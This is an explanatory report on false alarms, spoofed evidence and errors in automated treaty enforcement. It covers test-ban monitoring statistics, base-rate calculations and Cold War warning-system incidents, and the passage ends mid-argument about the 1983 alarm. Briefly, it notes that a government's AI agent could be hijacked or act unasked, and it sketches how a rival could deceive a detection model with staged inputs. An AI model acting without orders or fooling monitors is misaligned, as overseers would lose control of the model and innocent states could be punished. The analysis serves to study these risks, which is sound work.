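# False alarms, spoofed evidence and errors in automated treaty enforcement

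## What automated treaty enforcement is and where errors enter

Automated treaty enforcement would use one machine both to determine from sensor data that a state has broken an international agreement and to penalise that state for it. Governments would settle the rules, sensors and penalties in advance, and nobody would make a new political decision in each case. A speed camera that issues its own fines works the same way. No such system exists for any treaty. The closest precedent was the UN "snapback", under which old sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, but a government still had to trigger it.

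No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a promise to disarm or to forgo a technology is only as credible as the other side's ability to detect a violation and respond to it. Even governments that suspect a violation may keep quiet, for instance because the violator has a powerful ally. A machine that responded to every violation it detected would make the promise more credible, but it would also respond whenever it detected one by mistake.

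An automated enforcement system can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a finding of breach when the accused state complied. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to find a breach when the state did violate the treaty. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by making the system quicker or slower to accuse, but this increases the other kind.

### Who monitors, judges and punishes today

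Existing treaties divide the work into four jobs. Monitoring means collecting data and reporting what happened. Verification means checking those reports against what the treaty permits. The third job is judging whether the state broke its obligations, and the fourth is enforcement, which can range from a public rebuke to sanctions or force.

Treaties rely on either the parties themselves or an international body for monitoring and verification. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left the gate. Treaties among many states used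 an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. The largest such institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities.

Governments still decide whether a state has broken a treaty and how to respond, and much can happen between the two decisions, as it did with Iran. IAEA inspectors had detected uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites, and the agency opened a long investigation, as ABC News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board, on which member states vote, found Iran in non-compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities soon afterwards, as Alvira recounts in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions,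 required a separate resolution. The board adopted it only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, with Russia and China among the opponents, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the attacks for the dispute over inspectors' access, as Xinhua reported in *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

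Fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral. An automated enforcer could cut that to hours by removing the votes. The votes are slow and political, but they also give someone a chance to ask whether the evidence is sound.

### The chain from event to penalty

Automated enforcement would require a chain of eight steps: an event occurs, a sensor registers it, a data link carries the reading, and the system detects a signal in the data, classifies its cause, attributes the event to a state, finds a breach and imposes a penalty.

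Much of the monitoring needed for automated enforcement already operates for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because it still lacks some of the 44 ratifications it needs, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, operates the sensors provisionally. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321. They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

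Readings travel to Vienna over a dedicated network. Digital signatures and satellite timestamps let the centre check that nobody has altered the data on the way, as the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains. Rodents can damage the cables, according to the same page. In 2025 the network was available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. Power cuts and maintenance at some sites caused most of the shortfall. A real explosion is easier to miss while a station is not sending data.

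The CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the next step, detection. Software picks out disturbances at each station and then works out which signals from different stations came from the same source, on days that typically include more than 100 earthquakes. It issues three successive lists of events without human review, the first within an hour and the last within six. The lists include some false events and omit some real ones, and the software sometimes merges two events into one or splits one into two. Analysts therefore review every entry on the last list, which cuts the number of events that merit further attention by about half. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to produce the analysts' starting list, which they still review.

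Classification is again partly automatic. Earthquakes typically produce small P-waves (the fastest seismic waves) and large S-waves (slower ones), while explosions usually do the reverse. A very deep event cannot have a human cause, because nobody can place a bomb that far down. Screening software removes events that look natural and keeps the rest as potentially suspicious. But seismic and acoustic data cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive traces can, but the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station, and analysts then have to use weather models to trace their path backwards and estimate their source.

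The existing chain stops here, because the treaty's Protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. An automated enforcer would also attribute the event, decide whether it broke the treaty and impose a penalty, and its designers would have to choose when it acts. Acting on the six-hour list would mean penalizing a state before any analyst had reviewed the event, while waiting for radioactive traces would give up most of the speed that made automation attractive.

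### What has been proposed

The boldest proposal is *Freeing Thucydides*, a July 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong that its writer labels speculative. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. It argues that rivals nearly always have some settlement that both would prefer to a costly war, but they fight anyway, partly because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain once it has disarmed. Courts and police solve this problem within a country, but nobody does so between rival powers, and the post proposes that advanced AI systems could. An AI in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. States could then surrender their military power to it in exchange for an agreed share of whatever they want from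 the future.

This works only if the AIs can construct such a deal and people trust the AIs. The post concedes that inspecting an AI's internal parameters does not by itself reveal how it will behave, that someone could sabotage a jointly built successor, and that every means of verification itself needs verifying. It argues that an agreement needs only enough verification, and that parties will accept some uncertainty and small expected losses if the alternative is war. That is plausible for a missed violation, where the loss is whatever the cheat gains before the others notice, but much less so for a false positive, where the harm depends on the penalty. The post does not address the case where the enforcer holds all the military power, in which one mistaken finding could ruin a state that had kept its word and no outside power would be left to reverse it.

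A commenter also objected that as the stakes rise, each side's fear of losing may become intolerable and lead to war before any agreement is ready. On this view, the argument works only if AI improves coordination faster than it raises the danger. According to the post, rapid change makes promises harder to trust but also increases the pressure to negotiate. It is not known which effect is stronger.

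*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes something much narrower. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, would follow their government's instructions except where those would breach a designated treaty. Because the state's own AI systems would apply the treaty, other parties would need less intrusive inspection to feel safe. Such an agent restrains only the state that deploys it. If it misreads the treaty and refuses a lawful order, its own government bears the consequences, and no foreign state is punished for a breach it did not commit.

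*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to prevent the premature development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. According to a *Summary* from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), member states could respond to credible evidence of a forbidden project with sanctions and, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military attacks. People would still make the decision, so enforcement would not be automated, but a wrong finding could lead to an attack on a data centre.

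It would also lack some of the tools available under older treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that arms-control verification has relied on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nothing comparable can yet detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. The draft partly avoids this problem by tracking chips, which are physical and countable, but it is harder to establish what the chips are computing.

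Andersson Sundén and colleagues would automate a smaller step, the decision to start an inspection. They propose triggering one when computing activity looks anomalous, because states have historically failed to request challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. A false positive would mean an unwelcome inspection for the accused state.

### Five ways to accuse the wrong state

A false positive can come about in five ways:

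1. **Nothing happened.** Noise, a fault or a software error produced a signal with no event behind it, like the unreal entries on the automatic lists in Vienna.
2. **Something lawful was misread.** A real but innocent event, natural or man-made, looked like a breach, as when a Soviet warning system took sunlight on clouds for American missiles in 1983.
3. **The evidence was made up.** Someone fabricated the record itself, for example by forging shipping papers for a banned chemical.
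4. **The sensor or the model was deceived.** The record is genuine, but someone staged what the sensor saw or tampered with the model that interprets it, for example by parking inflatable missile launchers under a satellite's path.
5. **A breach occurred, but someone else committed it.** Hackers, say, take over a government's AI agent and use it to attack a network that a treaty protects.

*Treaty-Following AI* treats this last kind of hijacking as a serious risk. It also notes that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government ordered an act or its AI agent did it unasked, and might assume the worst.

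The same alarm can arise in any of these ways. Suppose a treaty bans nerve agents, with automatic air samplers along every border and an enforcer that freezes a violator's foreign reserves. A sampler downwind of an industrial town in the fictional country of Norland reports nerve agent. The model that classifies the readings assigns a 98% probability that nerve agent is present, and the enforcer freezes Norland's reserves.

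Perhaps a worn filter gave a false reading. A second sampler nearby would then have shown clean air, and a rule requiring two readings would have prevented the mistake. If instead a factory had leaked pesticide, which can belong to the same chemical family as nerve agents, the second sampler would agree with the first, and the rule would make the enforcer more confident in a wrong answer. In that case, Norland would need a more specific chemical test or an inspector to visit the factory.

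A rival could break into the data link and insert a nerve agent reading that no sampler recorded. A digital signature would expose the forgery at once, while an inspector in the town would find nothing but could not prove that nothing had been there the week before. The signature would not help if the rival instead sent someone to spray a harmless compound into the sampler's inlet, having learned that the detection model misclassifies it as nerve agent, because the sampler would have recorded a real compound and the data would have arrived unaltered. The protections against this are a guard on the sampler, a second instrument that works on a different principle, and a model that its builders have tested against deliberate tricks.

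In the last version, the nerve agent is real, but a third country's operatives released it in Norland so that Norland would be blamed. Every instrument identifies the chemical correctly, and better instruments would only strengthen the case against the wrong country. Norland needs a criminal investigation into who made the substance and who carried it there, which can take months. Meanwhile, the enforcer has made both errors in a single finding by punishing a state that complied and missing the one that did not.

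Worn filters and pesticide leaks happen at a steady rate, which engineers can measure over a few quiet years and allow for. A rival who forges data or stages an attack will choose a day when the penalty does Norland the most harm, so engineers can't use the quiet years to estimate how often this will happen.

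## Base rates: why most alarms can be false even when the monitor is accurate

To judge how far to trust an alarm, engineers need to know how common violations are as well as the monitor's error rates. If violations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor is nearly always right, because innocent events are so numerous that misclassifying even a small share of them can produce more alarms than real violations do.

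The calculation needs three quantities. The base rate is how often real breaches occur, before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. The hit rate is the probability of an alarm given a real breach. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm given compliance, and it needs a unit, since one false alarm per thousand events is very different from one per thousand days. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the alarm is if there was a breach than if there was none. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, then gives:

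*odds of a breach after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in five, or 20%.

In the fictional Norland alarm, the model put the probability of nerve agent at 98%, which is odds of 49 to 1. Suppose its builders had trained it on laboratory samples, half of which contained nerve agent. The odds before any reading were then even, so the reading had a likelihood ratio of 49. If only one border sample in 10,000 contains nerve agent, the same reading gives odds of 49 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%. The enforcer would have frozen Norland's reserves because of a 98% figure that was correct only for the laboratory's mix of samples.

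### A worked example from the test ban

Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* reports that the reviewed bulletin of the test-ban data centre in Vienna, which lists events that analysts have checked, held 815,005 events for 2000 to 2024. That is about 32,600 a year, most of them earthquakes. A hypothetical automated enforcer could examine every event and flag those it classifies as nuclear tests. We assume that it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 events that are not tests, that it flags 90% of real tests, and that one secret test takes place per decade.

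The enforcer would be 99.99% accurate across all events, but it would raise about 3.3 false alarms a year and 0.09 true ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be right. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since the odds that any one event is a secret test start at 1 to 326,000, and a likelihood ratio of 9,000 raises them only to about 1 to 36. Catching every real test instead of 90% of them would barely change this. For 90% of alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 3.3 million events, or one false alarm a century.

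The answer also depends heavily on the assumed number of secret tests:

| Secret tests (assumed) | Alarms that are right, at 1 wrong flag in 10,000 events | Alarms that are right, at 1 wrong flag in 3.3 million events |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 0.3% | 47% |
| One a decade | 3% | 90% |
| One a year | 22% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is correct. The known nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature in 1996 are those of India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and all three governments announced theirs. There may have been no secret tests, though the disputed 2020 event at China's Lop Nur test site may have been one. A government that suspects its rival would choose a higher base rate than the rival would, so the two could disagree about whether to believe an alarm even if they agreed about everything the sensors recorded. An automated enforcer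 would need a single figure, which the parties would have to negotiate in advance.

The calculation treats all 32,600 events as equally suspect, although many are too deep or too remote to be tests. If the enforcer looked only at the 1% that occurred where a state could plausibly have set off a bomb, and its error rates stayed the same, about 73% of its alarms would be correct. But the error rates would probably rise, because the discarded events are the easy ones to classify and the remaining 1% most resemble explosions. A violator who knew the rule could also choose a site outside the search area.

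### The curve that trades hits for false alarms

A classifier typically gives each event a score and flags those above a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the classifier's hit rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold. At one end the classifier flags nothing, so both rates are zero, and at the other it flags everything, so both are 100%. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal between the two ends, and a good classifier produces a curve well above it. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along its curve, so raising the curve takes better sensors or analysis.

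In the test-ban example, reducing false alarms can mean missing many more tests. Suppose that the scores of innocent events follow a bell curve and that the scores of real tests follow another of the same width, five standard deviations higher. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 innocent event in 10,000 then catches 90% of tests, as in the example. If the designers raised the threshold until 90% of alarms were correct, the monitor would catch only about 45% of tests. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how the other side reacts to the choice.

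### How often the test-ban network is wrong

The Vienna centre's records show how often software wrongly decides that an event happened. They do not provide a false alarm rate for the later step of accusation, because the centre never declares an event to be a nuclear test.

From July 2018 to July 2019, about 56% of the events on the final automatic list had no match in the reviewed bulletin. Some of these were real events that the bulletin left out because too few stations recorded them. According to Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), 26% of the events that analysts saved in 2022 did not qualify for the bulletin, up from 4% in 2002, when fewer stations contributed.

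A fairer estimate is that analysts reject about a third of automatic events. Between January 2018 and April 2021, the final automatic list contained 195,941 events, and analysts saved 160,470. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that about 20% of the events analysts save do not appear on the automatic list. If that share held throughout, about 128,000 of the saved events came from the list, and analysts rejected the other 68,000 or so listed events or merged them with neighbouring ones.

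The software also misses some events, which analysts add by hand. Ali and Alamneh put their share at 17 to 21% of all events. Most are below magnitude 4, and they often occur in regions with a lot of background noise. The software detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which measured only 4.1. But a state testing in secret would aim for a small explosion, in the range where analysts most often have to add events by hand.

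Analysts also correct the details of events that the software did find. In 2023 they changed the arrival time of about 42% of the signals they examined from the main seismic arrays and relabelled the wave type of about 33% (Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*). The software uses arrival times to locate events, so for an event near a border, an uncorrected time could lead an enforcer to accuse the wrong country.

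### What NET-VISA changed

NET-VISA, the machine-learning program due to produce the analysts' starting list, applies Bayes' rule directly. The older software searches a grid of points on the Earth for combinations of signals that could share an origin. NET-VISA instead proposes events and compares two explanations for each: that the event happened and produced the signals, or that it did not and the signals were noise or echoes of something else. It estimates from past bulletins how often each station misses a signal or records a spurious one.

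NET-VISA's main improvement over the older software was that it missed fewer events. Over the same thirteen months in 2018 and 2019, it found 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, while the older software found 70%. But 53% of NET-VISA's own events had no match in the bulletin, hardly better than the older software's 56%. When analysts began using NET-VISA as an extra source in January 2018, they saved 4.6% more events, or about seven more a day. In two earlier trials, only 36% and 42% of the extra events it suggested turned out to be real. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos add that some of its events do not meet the centre's rules for defining an event, and that applying them lowers its performance by 5%.

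This balance was partly deliberate. When the developers chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, they gave a false event one tenth the weight of a missed one. That makes sense when an analyst will delete the false event the next day, but it would be reckless if a penalty followed automatically. An automated enforcer therefore could not simply take over software tuned for human review.

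NET-VISA also contains a base rate, in the form of a map of where earthquakes have occurred, with a small allowance for events anywhere else. The program could therefore dismiss an explosion in a quiet region as noise. This did not happen with North Korea's 2013 test, which received a score of 821.5, because the penalty for its unusual location was only 12.7. The same penalty would matter more for a much smaller test, which would produce weaker signals.

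### Ocean waves and medical isotopes

Explosions in the atmosphere produce infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, which the network detects with arrays of sensitive pressure sensors. *False alarms and the IMS infrasound network* (Arrowsmith, 2018) was the first attempt to measure how many nonexistent events this part of the network would report.

Arrowsmith had no complete list of real events to check against, and so removed the real events from the data. *The False Alarm Rate of the International Monitoring System Infrasound Network* (2018), a presentation of the work, describes simulations based on a year of detections from 48 arrays, as recorded by two detection programs, one much more cautious than the other. Some simulations replaced these detections with random times and directions. Others kept the real detections but moved each to a random time within a week. Signals from a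 real explosion would then no longer line up across arrays, so any event the software assembled had to be false.

When the software required agreement between only two arrays, it produced tens to hundreds of false events a day across the network, depending on detector sensitivity. Requiring three arrays greatly reduced the number. The remaining false events clustered over the oceans, and even the more conservative program produced many over the North Atlantic in winter. The main cause was microbaroms, low-frequency sound generated by ocean waves, although both programs were designed to exclude it. Arrowsmith concluded that the network may be too sparse to build two-array events automatically without an unmanageable number of false alarms. Waterfalls, dams, gas flares and surf also cause false events. They are too local to count as events themselves, but Arora and Mialle (2015) found that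 their repetitive signals often match by chance at several stations.

Radioactive xenon poses a different problem, because a correct reading can come from a lawful source. Xenon can seep out of an underground explosion and show that it was nuclear, but plants that make medical isotopes release it too. Saey, Bowyer and Ringbom (2010), in *Isotopic noble gas signatures released from medical isotope production facilities*, attribute most detections to strong, regular releases from very few of these plants. When a Canadian reactor stopped making medical isotopes in late 2016, detections fell at stations in Virginia and Newfoundland. *Setting the baseline for estimated background observations at IMS* compared estimates of civilian emissions with measurements from 2014 and found that, for most stations, the expected and detected levels of xenon-133 were of the same order of magnitude.

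Detecting xenon is therefore weaker evidence of a test than it first appears. Suppose a station detects xenon-133 on one day in three. Even if every secret test were certain to send xenon over that station, a detection would be at most three times as likely on the day the plume was due as on an ordinary day, a likelihood ratio of 3. The proportions of different xenon isotopes can help distinguish a bomb from a medical isotope plant, but the network rarely detects any isotope except xenon-133. More sensitive detectors now coming into service may pick up the other isotopes more often, but they may also pick up more civilian releases. The CTBTO is working with isotope producers on a voluntary emissions limit, which would make innocent detections rarer and so make each detection stronger evidence.

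### When sensors agree for the wrong reason

In Norland, a pesticide leak would have caused a false alarm in a second sampler as easily as in the first. The sensors' likelihood ratios multiply, and confidence grows very quickly, only if their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

Suppose that each sensor has a hit rate of 90% and wrongly flags 1 innocent event in 1,000. Each alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 900. Now suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that sets off every sensor at once. With one secret test per decade among 32,600 events a year, the probability that an alarm is right would be:

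| Sensors that all raise an alarm | If errors are independent | If a tenth of the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Two | 71% | 2% |
| Three | 99.96% | 2% |

The shared cause affects 1 innocent event in 10,000, so adding more sensors of the same kind cannot reduce the joint false alarm rate below that. An enforcer programmed to multiply likelihood ratios would report near certainty after the third alarm and would almost always be wrong.

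In Arrowsmith's simulations, three arrays seldom agreed by accident when detections were purely random. Other simulations moved real detections to different times within the same week, which preserved the effects of that week's weather. In these, false three-array events came in bursts when microbaroms were strong. A single storm can disturb several arrays, just as a single release from an isotope plant can drift over several xenon stations.

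Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to make errors for the same reason. For example, a medical plant that releases xenon does not shake the ground, so it would not also set off a seismic sensor. Even then, designers should measure how often the sensors raise false alarms together, because multiplying their separate rates assumes that their errors are independent, which may not be true.

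### False alarms in proposed AI agreements

Agreements on AI have no comparable monitoring record. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They assessed how prone each mechanism would be to false alarms but published no ratings or error rates, though they explain where some false alarms would come from.

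One source of false alarms is trying to work out from outside what a data centre's chips have been doing. An inspector could compare the hours the chips ran with the hours the owner's declared work should have taken. The expected hours depend on how efficiently the chips ran, which can vary from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical maximum. To prevent cheating, the inspector would assume high efficiency. If the inspector assumes 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, the declared work accounts for just 80% of the chip-hours, and the company seems to be hiding the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest using an efficiency that companies can reach in practice and helping slower ones to reach it.

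Inspectors could also re-run part of a declared computation and compare the results. Honest results may differ slightly, because rounding on many chips depends on the order in which they add numbers. Baker and colleagues think that engineers could remove these differences when a finished model is answering questions, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to reproduce exactly, though in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Whistleblower programmes that reward people for reporting violations also give them a reason to invent some, so the programmes pay only when independent evidence confirms the allegation.

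Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, with each complete layer able to verify compliance by itself. This mainly reduces misses, since a cheat would have to get past all six. The effect on false alarms depends on how an enforcer combines the layers. If each layer had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors were independent, an enforcer that acted on any single alarm would have about a 6% chance of wrongly punishing a compliant state that year. Requiring alarms from at least two layers would cut this to about 0.15%, but the enforcer would miss more violations. The errors might well not be independent, though. If an honest company adopted a new training method, both its power use and the traffic between its chips could change, setting off false alarms in two layers at once.

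More frequent checks would catch violations sooner, but they also create more chances for error. Baker and colleagues mention intervals from a few months down to a few days. If 1 check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, a company checked four times a year would be falsely accused about once every 250 years, and one checked every three days about once every eight years.

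## Early-warning false alarms and what stopped them

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect a nuclear attack before the missiles landed. Both networks raised false alarms, and officers had only minutes to judge them. Four cases show what can go wrong between a sensor and a decision. No real event caused the alarms in 1979 and 1980, while in 1983 and 1995 the sensors picked up something real but harmless.

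### How often the American system raised an alarm

NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, ran the American warning system from inside a mountain in Colorado. It sent its findings to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, gave the official counts:

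| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore had to consider a possible attack about once every four days, though none ever occurred. The routine calls mostly concerned heat sources that resembled missile exhaust, or sensors that operators had repositioned. The counts exclude errors by computers and communications equipment. NORAD thought these happened two or three times a year, but kept no record of them before June 1980.

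Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the call, described the incident the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact was passing, and the duty officer decided not to bring in the defense secretary. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

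### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to the declassified records.

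Accounts differ on what the screens showed and how long the alarm lasted. In a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles. He said officers noticed anomalies within a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six. According to a later National Security Archive summary, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown was defending his own department's system.

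It is clearer how the error was caught. Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from some sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, so their officers could see that the two disagreed. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bombers and missiles went on full alert.

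NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The 1980 alarms came from messages that NORAD continuously sent to the other posts to confirm that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s.

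SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first warning, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), from the independent research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reconstructs what followed. SAC's screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

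Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had recognised within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different posts had different numbers. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes in, which Hart and Goldwater explain as a way of closing the incident. According to the blog, this explanation is too generous, because NORAD had judged the warning false nine minutes earlier. The conference also led to further precautions, and a Pacific Command aircraft took off.

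Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC ordered crews to start their engines again, and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other posts ended their conference. The NORAD paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) traces both alarms, and a brief one on 28 May, to the same bad chip.

NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts, so it added a display of its outgoing messages. It also changed the format of the test messages, and SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before acting in most cases. An automated enforcer would need to make the same comparison, because a digital signature applied after the faulty chip would have certified the false numbers as genuine.

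Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting bomber engines is a much smaller step than launching missiles. SAC could risk acting on a warning it had not yet checked because the bombers could stand down.

### Sunlight on clouds

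The Soviet Oko early-warning satellites detected missiles by the infrared light of their exhaust. Sunlight reflected from the Earth also contains infrared, and the designers had to keep it from swamping the sensors. They chose elongated orbits from which the satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Reflected sunlight had to pass through a lot of air to reach the sensors, and the air absorbed much of it.

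When the false alarm occurred, shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 km above northern Europe. The autumn equinox had passed a few days earlier, and around that time of year the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have hit the sun at the moment of the alarm.

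They suggest that high clouds above Malmstrom then reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Clouds usually scatter light in every direction, but at this angle they could have acted as mirrors and sent far more of it one way. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air to absorb the light. The grazing view, which was meant to remove sunlight, therefore made it brighter. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer reported one launch, then more, up to five.

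Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, but what the Soviet Union did next fits it. In 1984 it apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Soviet satellites could then always see the missile fields from two very different angles, and sunlight could not produce a mirror reflection towards both at once. Russia may now find that check harder to maintain. Headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* reported that it apparently had three early-warning satellites in March 2025 and described them that December as "not in good shape".

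### What is known about Petrov's decision

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the satellite control centre that night and reported the alarm as false. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, so most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

Chatham House, a British research institute, draws on these interviews in a study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. He also distrusted the satellites, which had been rushed into service. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he believed the system could not reach that rating in those conditions. Neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed a launch. He also spoke of a gut feeling and put the odds of a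 real attack at 50/50.

The lack of radar detections was probably weaker evidence of a false alarm than later accounts imply. Ground radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, and gave at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from satellites. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to a note added to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. At that point the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real.

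*Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, disputes the popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. According to the post, the computer sent alarms up the chain of command automatically, whereas some retellings, such as *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), say that Petrov kept this one from his superiors. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm. Soviet plans also did not allow a launch on warning alone. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate, and would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. The post still credits Petrov with courage, since he could not have known what would happen if he had confirmed the attack.

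### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from a submarine, possibly the start of an attack. Kimball recounts that President Boris Yeltsin later said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alarm ended.

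The equipment had worked, and the radar had correctly tracked a real rocket. The false alarm happened because Norway's notice of the launch, issued weeks earlier, had not reached the radar crews. Chatham House treats the case as evidence that sharing information matters even when relations are friendly. A machine could do better here, since it could check every track against a shared list of announced launches and would not lose the notice between offices.

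### Would a machine have acted in 1983?

The 1983 alarm is the usual example of why a machine should not have the final decision. Applied to an automated enforcer, the argument runs:

1. An automated enforcer acts when its evidence passes a threshold set in advance.
2. The Soviet computer reported five launches at its highest level of reliability, which would have passed any threshold based on that rating.
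3. Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the computer.
4. No other automatic check would have contradicted the computer before the enforcer acted.
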